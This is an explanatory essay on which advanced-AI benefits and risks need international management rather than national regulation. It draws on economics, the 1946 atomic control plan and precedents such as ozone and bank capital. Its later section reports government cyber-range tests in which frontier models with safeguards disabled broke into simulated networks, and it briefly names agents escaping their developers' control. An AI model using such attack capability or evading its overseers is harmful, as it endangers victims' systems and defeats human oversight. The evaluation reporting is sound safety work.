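# Which benefits and risks of advanced AI require international management, and which can be left to national regulation

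## What does it mean to say that an AI issue requires international management?

Advanced AI here means highly capable, general-purpose AI systems, as in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). "Frontier" models are the most capable of these systems at a given time. Under national regulation, one state, or the European Union acting as a single jurisdiction, makes and enforces its own rules, including rules for foreign firms that sell there. International management is any arrangement in which two or more states jointly set, carry out or check policy. Many AI issues have some international side, but that alone does not mean they need international management, as two cases show.

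Suppose that employers in one country use an AI tool to rank job applicants, and the tool marks down members of a minority. The people harmed live in that country, and the employers answer to its courts. Its legislature can require tests, order compensation or ban the product, even if a foreign company built it, because the company must enter that market to sell it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes two failures of public systems that did grave harm but were also within the reach of national institutions. In Australia, the government had to rescind 400,000 wrongful welfare debts after the "Robodebt" scheme. In the Netherlands, an algorithm pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty with mistaken demands to repay child benefits, and the government resigned over it.

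Now suppose that a company in the same country publishes a model that is good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Training such a model takes a great deal of compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If the company lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight. Users can run it, alter it and share copies, and nobody can recall it. A hospital abroad may then face attackers in a third country. The hospital's government had no say in the release, and banning the model at home would not stop the attackers from using it.

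Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it can help or harm: the hospital's own technicians could use the model to repair their systems. Ho and colleagues gave a similar example from chemistry, where systems that speed up drug discovery could also reinvent dangerous chemicals. The damage to the hospital is what economists call an externality, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision. This externality is cross-border, so the country where the company is based has little reason to consider it.

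### Four kinds of goods

Economists use two properties of a good to describe who can benefit from it and who pays for it. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for the rest. The examples in the table come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues.

| Kind of good | Can the holder keep others out? | Does one party's use leave less for others? | International example |
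|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | Yes | An oil reserve that crosses a border |
| Club | Yes | No | A satellite network |
| Common | No | Yes | Ocean fish stocks |
| Public | No | No | A stable climate |

Different parts of AI fall into different categories of goods. Blomquist and colleagues class compute and specialised talent as private goods, because they are rivalrous and excludable, whereas the knowledge that safety research produces often behaves like a public good. A model that a company offers only to paying customers is close to a club good. Open weights are non-rivalrous and non-excludable, which makes them a public good only in the technical sense, since attackers and defenders can use the same file.

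Global public goods are prone to free-riding. Each state or company can benefit from the safety work of others without contributing, so together they do less of it than all of them would want. But a global public good may not need an international agreement if some actors gain enough from it to supply it whether or not anyone else contributes. Blomquist and colleagues call such actors a "privileged group", a term they borrow from the economist Mancur Olson. A great power might supply AI safety in this way, by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests, though they add that uncoordinated decisions by great powers may also feed a race. Classifying an issue as a global public good therefore helps identify where undersupply is likely, but not whether a single country could still do enough.

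### Effects abroad, gains from cooperation, and need

People who call for international rules on AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The weakest meaning is that what one country does about an issue affects other countries. This is true of almost everything in AI. The biased hiring tool affects other countries as soon as its developer exports it, but each importing country can still test the tool or keep it out.

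A stronger claim is that states would do better with a joint policy than with separate ones. Ho and colleagues point out that inconsistent national rules can slow the spread of AI, because developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules do not fit. Common standards would remove some of these obstacles. A country that keeps its own standards faces delay and expense, but it can still protect its people. However, Blomquist and colleagues warn that negotiating an international agreement about a safety measure could waste time and resources where individual organisations can carry it out effectively.

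The word "requires" should be reserved for the strongest claim, that no country can get an adequate result without cooperation, whatever it does by itself. Testing this claim means considering everything a country could do alone, including setting rules for its home market, building technical defences and putting pressure on foreign firms. Ho and colleagues apply a similar condition to a possible international governance body for AI, which they say may be valuable if the risks are global in scope and "unilateral technical defenses are not sufficient" against them. For the published model, much depends on whether the hospital can repair its software before the attackers get in. If defenders with the same model can usually do so, national policy may be enough, even though the effects abroad are large. If they cannot, every country with a developer able to publish such a model has to exercise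 restraint before release.

The literature sometimes confuses reasons why AI attracts international governance with reasons why it requires it. Tallberg and colleagues give two reasons why AI is becoming a subject of global governance: its externalities cross borders, and the firms that develop it operate in many jurisdictions, so regulation has to be "transboundary" as well. Both observations are correct, but the second does not show that international management is needed. Multinational firms also sell cars and medicines, which countries regulate individually at the point of sale. The same article makes a better argument about competition. If states with laxer rules gain an edge, others may loosen theirs in response, and then no state can maintain an adequate rule alone, even if it knows what the rule should be. Where that happens, it supports the claim that international management is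 required. The number of international initiatives does not support that claim. A Council of Europe inventory cited by Tallberg and colleagues lists 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations from 2015 to 2021 and 154 by national authorities, which is evidence of interest in joint work but not of a need for it.

Whether an issue requires international management depends heavily on what counts as an "adequate" result. Two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about the need for it, because one would tolerate a certain number of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals each year, as societies tolerate some fraud, while the other fears a single catastrophe. Anyone arguing that international management is needed must therefore specify what result they would accept, and for which countries. A country with a large market can often make foreign developers accept its terms,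 so it would be false to say that no country can manage alone. Small importers often lack that power and need partners.

Whether an issue requires international management is a separate question from whether states would agree to it. States make many agreements that are merely convenient, and they can refuse ones they need. Ho and colleagues describe negotiations over verification, the means by which parties check on one another, as always fraught and often unsuccessful, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of failure. The absence of a treaty is therefore poor evidence that none is needed.

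### Degrees of management

Showing that an issue needs international management does not settle how much it needs. In the lightest form, states share information. Ho and colleagues imagine an expert commission on frontier AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments. States can go further and adopt compatible standards, so that a product or test accepted in one country can be accepted in another. Such standards are mostly what lawyers call soft law, which also includes guidelines, recommendations and codes of conduct. Treaties are hard law and bind the states that join them.

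Once rules are binding, each party has reason to check whether the others obey them. Monitoring also varies in strength. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, states report on themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization monitors whether countries have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. States may bar flights from places that lack its certification, so they can enforce the joint standard through control of their own airspace. For AI, the most intrusive version that Ho and colleagues discuss would detect and inspect large data centres, somewhat as international inspectors check nuclear plants. They expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

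Under joint ownership, states hold something in common, such as a laboratory, a model or a stock of nuclear fuel. This can demand less of them than other forms of international management. A shared laboratory for AI safety research, modelled on the European physics centre CERN, would demand less of its members than letting foreign inspectors into their data centres, because no member would have to give up its own work. Joint ownership is the most demanding arrangement when it is exclusive, as one government once proposed.

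### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The main precedent for sorting a technology into international and national parts is a 1946 plan for controlling atomic energy. In January of that year, the United States Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, with David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, as chairman. Their plan appeared in March as Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

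The consultants (Barnard and colleagues) first considered the most popular proposal of the time, under which nations would promise not to build atomic bombs and inspectors would check on them. They rejected it unanimously. Peaceful and military work involved much the same steps, so inspectors would have to find out what an operator intended to do with a lawful product. One type of enrichment plant alone would need about 300 inspectors. Rivalry was a deeper problem, because as long as nations ran such plants, each would suspect the others, and the suspicion would itself be a motive to cheat. The consultants also started from the premise, declared by the American, British and Canadian leaders the previous November, that no adequate military defence against the bomb existed and that no nation could keep a monopoly of it. Together, these points argue that international management was needed in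 the strict sense, because countries could not make themselves safe either by acting alone or by cooperating only through promises and inspection.

They did not conclude that an international body should run everything. In the chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on "safe" and "dangerous" activities, they argued that a total monopoly would be hard to live under, would chafe, and might in time cost the security plan its support. Open work in universities and industry would also keep the international body's experts from growing stale. So they looked for a dividing line. An activity was dangerous if it solved any one of three problems in making a bomb:

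- obtaining the raw materials;
- producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quality and quantity;
- turning those materials into weapons.

Uranium mining counted as dangerous, although a mine by itself cannot make a bomb. An activity counted as safe if, with minimal supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, whatever its operators intended.

By this criterion, a new Atomic Development Authority would own and operate the facilities for mining and refining uranium, enriching it, producing plutonium in reactors and researching atomic explosives. Nations and private firms would keep the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science, small research reactors and, as a more marginal case, power reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope that spoiled it for bombs but not for power. The consultants estimated that anyone who diverted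 the fuel of one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it. They expected about half of all atomic power to be open to competition.

The division also made enforcement simpler. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any uranium mine run by a country is a warning sign, and nobody has to prove what the ore is for.

Two of the physical assumptions behind the line were wrong. That April, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, warned that denaturing could not provide safety by itself, and that it would be unwise to count on it for even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no separation plants already existed. Their statement is reproduced with the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) goes further and says that denaturing in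 the sense the plan assumed is not technically possible. The consultants had also thought that rich uranium deposits occurred in few places. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that by the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant and controlling the mines was no longer workable. The consultants had at least written that the line "will not stay fixed" and made its constant re-examination one of the Authority's duties.

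Political disagreement ended the plan before geological facts could make it unworkable. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the American negotiator Bernard Baruch adopted most of the plan but added certain punishment for violators, which no member of the United Nations Security Council could veto. He presented this version on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on atomic weapons first, enforcement measures afterwards, and the veto intact. In December ten members of the United Nations commission on atomic energy voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to the chronology in Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), the talks reached an admitted stalemate in May 1948 and were suspended in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb by then.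 The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, oversees nuclear activities but does not own them, whereas the Authority would have owned them.

There is strong evidence that the Baruch Plan was impossible, but whether it was necessary is harder to judge. In a later recollection quoted in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined": mistrust was growing, interests clashed around the world, and by the middle of 1946 the American side was negotiating only for propaganda. On necessity, the consultants had called the chances of safeguarding the future "hopeless" if nations carried on the dangerous activities. Nations did carry them on and built well over 50,000 weapons, but they have not fought a nuclear war. A sceptic can say that deterrence,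 a national policy, produced an adequate result. A defender of the plan can answer that what Summerscales calls "a fragile pact of mutual vulnerability" was never adequate, and that the world was lucky. More history will not settle this, because the two disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

The method is harder to apply to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private firms lead AI development, that the technology is already in use around the world, and that it is harder to verify what others are doing with it. The criterion also fits AI badly, because the same model weights can serve a tutor and an attacker. Few highly capable models would count as safe regardless of what their users intend, whereas the consultants could tell a medical tracer from a uranium mine. The line between safe and dangerous also moves faster for AI. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a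 year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

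## How can the cases be sorted?

AI has few physical markers like those the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants relied on, so sorting AI issues requires looking at which states bear an effect, which have the power to change it, and what a state would lose by acting alone. Five questions cover most of this.

1. Does the effect cross borders? If it stays at home, national regulation is normally enough, unless question 3 shows that competition prevents the country from keeping its own rule.
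2. Does the effect depend on a resource that few states control? If so, those states can act on it, and an arrangement among them may do.
3. Does acting alone put a state behind in a race? A race is a situation in which each country would accept more caution if its rivals did too, but loses by being cautious alone.
4. Can the affected state protect itself, by keeping a product out, building defences or putting pressure on foreign firms?
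5. Do the gains from joint rules exceed what the rules cost?

The early questions depend largely on facts about the technology and the market, but the last one depends on estimates that people will always dispute. An issue requires international management in the strict sense when three conditions all hold: its effects cross borders or a race is under way, the affected states cannot protect themselves adequately, and no state with the power to solve the problem has enough reason to do so alone. The answer to the fifth question then determines whether joint rules are worth having.

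### Four settled cases

Ozone depletion is the standard example of an effect that crosses borders. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thin the ozone layer wherever anyone releases them, and the extra ultraviolet radiation reaches other countries. The United States still had good reason to act first. It banned most aerosol uses in 1978, and in the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that further controls would pay for themselves at home even if no other country followed. But the United States could not protect the ozone layer alone, because other countries could increase production. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its parties to cuts and restricted their trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

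Satellite orbits illustrate the second question. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stays over one spot because it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. All such satellites share a single ring, and those that sit too close together on the same frequencies interfere with each other. In the 1970s few states could launch satellites, and the others feared that the best positions would be gone before they could use them. In the 1980s the members of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for radio frequencies, agreed on a plan that reserves at least one position for every country in certain frequency bands. The launching states needed to coordinate to avoid interfering with one another, but they did not need a reserve for latecomers. States that hold a scarce resource may therefore manage it well enough for themselves, while everyone else depends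 on their restraint. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which proposes that firms renting out compute should check who their customers are, makes a similar point. It argues that even a purely American scheme would have global significance because the United States dominates cloud computing.

Bank capital is the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. A higher capital requirement makes a bank safer but its loans more expensive, so a country that raises the requirement alone may lose business to foreign banks. American and British supervisors faced this problem in the 1980s, when Japanese banks were expanding quickly with less capital relative to their assets. The two countries announced a common standard in January 1987, and by July 1988 the supervisors of a dozen rich countries had agreed in Basel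 on a minimum of 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Much of the damage from a failed bank falls on its own country, so each country might have had enough reason to act even without considering harm abroad, but competition made acting alone unattractive. A case may therefore still need international management when the answer to the first question is "no".

The usual model of such competition is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Barrett (1999), an economist who studies environmental treaties, notes that when the game is played only once, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good". Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) similarly find national standards promising for governing how companies deploy AI, but less viable where countries are already undercutting one another.

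Medicines licensing can be left to national regulation. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of its safety and had not approved it when doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects late in 1961. Thousands of children abroad were born with these defects, but very few in the United States. The harm could cross borders, but the United States could keep the drug off its market without any other country's consent. Regulators have since cooperated to align many of the tests that drug companies must run, which saves duplicate trials, but each regulator can still refuse a drug.

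The medicines case has two limits that matter for AI. A country without a competent agency cannot do what Kelsey did and must rely on others' judgement. Antibiotics are also an exception among medicines, because careless use in any country breeds resistant bacteria that spread to others. The answer to the fourth question can therefore differ between countries, and between products under the same law.

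States can also protect themselves by means other than border controls. Maas (2024), in a set of lecture slides titled *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, lists export controls, diplomatic pressure, deterrence and extraterritorial regulation, which changes conduct abroad by setting conditions for access to the home market. He warns that export controls may come too late, threats risk miscalculation, and extraterritorial rules can provoke rival rules. A fair answer to the fourth question has to consider both these instruments and their defects.

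### The questions in numbers

Suppose a state hosts an AI developer and is considering a safeguard that costs 30 units of money a year. The safeguard would cut the annual chance of a serious incident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. An incident would cost 1,000 at home and 4,000 abroad, so each year the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of 20 at home (2 per cent of 1,000) and 80 abroad (2 per cent of 4,000). This is case (a) in the table. In case (b), more of the damage would occur at home. Case (c) is the same as (b), except that the state would also lose 25 worth of business or influence to a rival state because of the safeguard's delay and expense.

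| Case | Loss prevented at home | Loss prevented abroad | Forfeited to a rival | Host's net gain if it acts alone | World's net gain | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 20 | 80 | 0 | −10 | 70 | Declines |
| (b) | 40 | 60 | 0 | +10 | 70 | Acts alone |
| (c) | 40 | 60 | 25 | −15 | 70 | Declines, unless the rival is bound too |

The world gains 70 in every case, including (c), where the 25 that the host loses goes to the rival and cancels out. But the three cases call for different policies. In (a) the host has no reason to pay 30 to save itself 20, and an agreement could correct that. In (b) a large spillover remains, 60 out of 100, but the host acts anyway, so any money spent on negotiating with it is wasted. In (c) the host declines to act only because of the rival.

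In general, let *h* be the loss that the safeguard prevents at home, *a* the loss it prevents abroad, *r* what the host loses to rivals, *c* the cost of the safeguard and *T* the cost of making and enforcing an agreement. The host acts alone if *h* − *r* is greater than *c*. An agreement improves on national policy only if *c* is greater than *h* − *r* but smaller than *h* + *a* − *T*. In case (a), a *T* above 70 would cancel the whole gain.

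How much agreement the host needs depends on how many countries share the loss. In case (a), the host is 10 short of breaking even. If a single neighbour would lose all 80, it could pay the host 15 and still be far better off, and the two would need little more than a contract. If eighty countries would lose 1 each, more than ten of them would have to pay before the host gained anything, and each would prefer that the others paid.

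Self-protection changes the calculation even more. Suppose that in case (a) the countries abroad could prevent their losses of 80 by spending 15 on better defences. The world would then gain 65 without any agreement, compared with 70 with the safeguard. Joint rules would add at most 5, and even a modest negotiation could cost that much.

A higher estimate of the danger does not always strengthen the case for an agreement. If the host believed that the safeguard cut the chance of an incident by four percentage points, it would expect to save 40 at home and would act alone, as in (b). Only a rival or disbelief in the estimate would then stop it from acting. The table also uses expected losses, so a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 20. For people who give extra weight to catastrophes, both the host's own reason to act and the value of binding others will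 be larger than the table shows.

### How contributions add up

The table has one safeguard and one host. More often, several states contribute to a result, and who must join depends on how their contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Suppose three countries put in 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. If total effort counts, the world gets 16. Under the weakest-link rule it gets 2, the smallest contribution. Under the best-shot rule it gets 9, the largest contribution, and the other two make no difference.

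In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied this scheme to relations between states. Limiting climate change depends on total effort. The large emitters have to take part, small ones can stay out without ruining the result, and every state is tempted to leave the cost to others. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, since the virus can spread from any country where it still circulates back to all the others. Every state has to take part, including those that lack the means, so richer states have a selfish reason to pay for vaccination abroad. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, which one capable state or a small group can supply, and a state in the asteroid's path has reason to do so even if no other state helps pay.

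Ranking the three rules by the temptation to free-ride gives a different order from ranking them by the number of participants needed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute one after another under each rule. As theory predicts, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule, where players who hold back also lower their own result, and highest under best shot, where players can hope that someone else will contribute instead. This is only partly reassuring about weakest-link cases among states. A state may contribute little because it lacks the means or does not want the result, whereas players in a laboratory can afford to contribute and share in the prize.

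AI policy includes both best-shot and weakest-link problems. Publishing a technique that makes models safer is close to a best-shot case, because every developer can use one laboratory's success. Keeping a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation is a weakest-link problem, because a single release makes the model available everywhere. A few willing states could support the safety research, but a rule on releases would have to apply in every country with a developer able to make such a model.

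Another of Barrett's examples is the coordination of international time. Once most countries set their clocks by a common standard, none gains by departing from it, so the standard needs no inspectors. Many technical standards for AI are probably similar. They can be hard to negotiate, because each state would like its own version adopted, but once agreed they need little enforcement. A rule that holds back competitors in a race does need enforcement, because every party gains by breaking it.

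### When countries want different things

Joint rules often hold every member to the same standard, which is a drawback when members want different things. The economist Wallace Oates analysed the trade-off between central and local provision in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralisation theorem applies when a public good benefits only the people of the place that supplies it and a central government could not supply it more cheaply. Letting each place choose its own level is then at least as efficient as any uniform level, and more efficient if the places want different levels. Spillovers are a reason for joint rules, because a government that chooses for itself ignores how its choice affects its neighbours.

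A small model shows how differences between countries weigh against spillovers across borders. Two countries each choose a level *x* of some AI safeguard, at a cost of *x*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Country A values a unit of its own safeguard at 4, and country B values a unit of its own at 8. Each also receives a fraction *s* of that value from every unit the other supplies. If each country acts alone, it raises its safeguard until the next unit costs as much as it is worth at home, so A chooses 4 and B chooses 8. Their combined gain is then 40 + 64*s*. The best uniform level is 6(1 + *s*), which yields a combined gain of 36(1 + *s*)². Separate national rules therefore do better when there is no spillover (40 against 36), but the uniform rule does better when half the value spills over (81 against 72).

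In this model, the uniform rule becomes the better choice when about 24 per cent of the value spills over. If the countries disagreed more, valuing the safeguard at 2 and 10, the threshold would be about 36 per cent. If both valued it at 6, any spillover would favour the uniform rule. Rules about bias in hiring tools resemble the first case, since most of the effect stays at home and societies differ over what counts as unfair treatment. Safeguards against the design of new pathogens resemble the last, because no government wants its population exposed to them.

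Oates had in mind a central government that can impose its decision. States have to consent to an international rule, and the model suggests why they might not. When half the value spills over, the uniform rule raises B's gain from 48 to 67.5 but lowers A's from 24 to 13.5. A would refuse unless B compensated it. Negotiators can also replace the uniform level with a minimum, or with different duties for different members. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Such flexible terms weaken the theorem's case for leaving matters to each state, though they give the parties more to bargain over.

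The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists similar drawbacks. Coordination constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with regulation and adapt rules to local conditions, and can involve long negotiations among countries with different values. These are reasons to answer the fifth question separately for each issue, since drawbacks that would rule out a common rule on privacy may be trivial compared with the harm from an engineered disease.

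### How researchers have sorted AI issues

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, made the most direct attempt to sort AI issues by the level at which states should handle them. They assessed nine policy areas using four factors that give states an incentive to govern jointly:

- cross-border externalities;
- regulatory arbitrage, which means moving a company, a training run or a service to a country with weaker rules;
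- uneven governance capacity, since some states lack the expertise to regulate AI well;
- interoperability, the compatibility of national rules and technical standards.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of internationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Duties for firms that rent out compute | Strong |
| Content provenance | Showing where an image, recording or text came from | Strong |
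| Model evaluations | Testing what models can do and how they behave | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting reports of failures and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Procedures for finding and reducing risks | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protecting personal data | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Recording where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Deciding who may obtain advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
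| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair outputs | Lower or mixed |

The four factors affect each area differently. Arbitrage is the obvious concern in compute-provider oversight, because customers can rent computing power from abroad. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* warns that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy highly might move to countries with lighter rules, which could in time erode the American lead. It therefore recommends approaching countries with many data centres first. Like companies, countries act strategically. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, examines how they use regulation to protect their interests in international competition.

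Interoperability probably matters more for content provenance, because a label that only one country's software can read is of little use once a video crosses a border. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a global network for tracing and authenticating AI-generated content, citing the work of international standards bodies as a precedent. It also proposes a common scale of AI risks modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events. Such a scale would help with both risk management and incident monitoring, since a report from one country is hard to use if others cannot tell how serious the incident was. Capacity seems the strongest reason to manage model evaluations internationally, because few governments have the staff and equipment to test a frontier model, and the rest could use their results.

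In the areas with lower or mixed benefits, the factors are weaker or conflict. A government can protect its own people from privacy violations and bias by setting conditions for foreign firms, and countries differ in what they want protected. Under Oates's theorem, such differences favour separate rules. Data provenance is less clear, because common formats would save developers trouble, but a country can demand records of training data from anyone who sells there. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the institutes that collaborated on the paper, concludes in its summary that governance in these four areas should develop at the national level or with less internationalisation.

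The ratings measure how much states would gain from acting together, not whether they can manage alone. The Centre's summary blurs this distinction by saying that the four factors determine which issues "require international cooperation". Maas, who co-wrote the paper, had separated AI problems that states can handle themselves, issues that "could benefit" from coordination, and a few that "may require" it in his slides earlier that year. He put standardisation and the avoidance of regulatory arbitrage in the middle group, and extreme risks, global public goods and races to the bottom in the last. By that division, two of the four factors suggest that cooperation is useful more than that it is necessary. The factors also leave out an affected state's ability to defend itself, which reduced the value of an agreement from 70 to 5 in the example above. The five areas with strong benefits are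 best read as candidates for joint management that still have to be tested against the fourth and fifth questions.

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that an international body might perform and mark which ones each of four aims requires. Spreading beneficial technology requires building consensus and distributing access, but no rulemaking. Harmonising regulation requires only standards and help in applying them. Safe development and use requires consensus as well, and they mark monitoring, safety research and control of inputs such as chips as "maybe". They mark monitoring and input control as a firm "yes" only for managing geopolitical risk factors, meaning the pressure on states to regulate too little for fear of losing an advantage. The most intrusive functions therefore go with the third of the five questions. A country that fears a race needs to know what its rivals are doing,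 whereas one that only wants compatible standards can check compatibility by examining the products.

*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (Dalton, 2026) starts from the type of cooperation problem. Dalton doubts that treaties could or should regulate something as ubiquitous as AI, and recommends separate regimes for discrete problems, guided by comparisons with earlier technologies. A narrow subject also gives negotiators less to disagree about. The main example is armed conflict, particularly autonomous weapons, which Dalton considers ripe for international rules.

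Dalton draws on the theory of rational institutional design, whose central statement is *The Rational Design of International Institutions* by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal. They explain differences between institutions by the problems states face: how many parties there are, whether they have an incentive to cheat, whether they disagree over who gets what, and how uncertain they are. These conditions shape who may join, how much an institution covers, how centralised it is, who controls it and how easily its terms can change. For instance, uncertainty is a reason to choose flexible terms, which matters for AI because the technology changes so fast.

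The three approaches agree about what can be left to national regulation. Ho and colleagues also list privacy and bias as matters for domestic rules, and nothing in Dalton's argument suggests that these need international management. The approaches disagree about how broad an institution should be and where to begin. Ho and colleagues sketch bodies for advanced AI in general, including one that would set safety standards for the most capable models, while Dalton would build a regime around one danger at a time. Dalton's leading case is military AI, which is not among the nine areas that Dennis and colleagues rate. Dalton's starting point is the most useful of the three for deciding what requires joint management, because the type of problem determines whether a state acting alone will fail. It is less helpful for capabilities that serve many purposes, where one model may raise several cooperation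 problems at once.

The disagreement is sharpest over chips. Dennis and colleagues find that internationalising chip distribution has lower or mixed benefits. Ho and colleagues treat control of inputs as a firm requirement for managing geopolitical risks, although they warn of significant trade-offs because the technology has so many uses. They cite the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already apply to China. Both judgements can be right because they concern different questions. A few states that already control the supply can restrict sales without a wider agreement, and may lose some of their freedom by joining one. But if rivals are to slow down together, each will want evidence that the others have done so, and a shared record of where the chips are is one of the few kinds they could check.

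## Which AI harms cross borders in ways one country cannot control?

An AI system can do harm in a country where nobody has bought or imported it, so customs checks cannot stop it as they can a chip or a drug. National action may still be enough if the victims have good defences, or if the state that hosts the developer stands to lose so much that it acts for its own sake. Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, agents that escape their developers' control and foreign influence campaigns differ widely in how well victims can defend themselves and how much the host state stands to lose.

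### AI-aided cyberattacks

In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries. According to Microsoft, it exploited a software flaw, details of which had been stolen from the US National Security Agency. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The stolen information, the attackers and these victims came from three different countries, but the audit office also found that every infected trust could have protected itself with fairly simple steps. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier.

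Whether they still would depends on how good AI systems become at attacking well-maintained networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures this on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a small, weakly defended range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into that range too. The figures in the table come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

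| OpenAI model | Successes on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The results therefore show what the models can do under those conditions, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Another test suggests that some targets were still out of reach in the autumn. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for their developers, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated "Hard", against 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top difficulty class.

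Actual attacks have lagged behind the test results. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September, though it said none of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So for now, as with WannaCry, organisations that do the basics well are much safer than those that do not. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a hospital's computers, while the hospital cannot risk its own defensive agent doing so.

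The United States hosts OpenAI and Anthropic and has a vast number of networks to protect, so it has a selfish reason to make developers guard the models they run on their own computers. Foreigners benefit from this too. But American regulators have little reason to consider the losses of a clinic in a country that cannot afford good defences. They also can do little about attackers who use other models. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to the spread of hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resale of access to closed ones.

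### Biological and chemical weapons

A person in one country could ask a model hosted in another for help making a weapon, and order materials from a third. How far the harm spreads depends on the weapon. A chemical agent does most of its damage near where it is released. The Aum Shinrikyo sect's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people, all of them in Japan. An infectious pathogen, by contrast, spreads wherever its carriers go, including to countries that had no connection with the model, the materials or the attacker.

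Public evidence of what AI adds is much thinner here than for cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop such weapons. These inconclusive tests are weaker evidence than a measurement of danger would be. AISI also tests models for chemical and biological capabilities, but the decisive experiment would be unethical, so testers rely on questions and harmless laboratory tasks. Governments also cannot wait to learn from incidents, as they partly can with cyberattacks, because the first incident might be a pandemic. The report calls this general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench measures that do not work and late action may leave people exposed.

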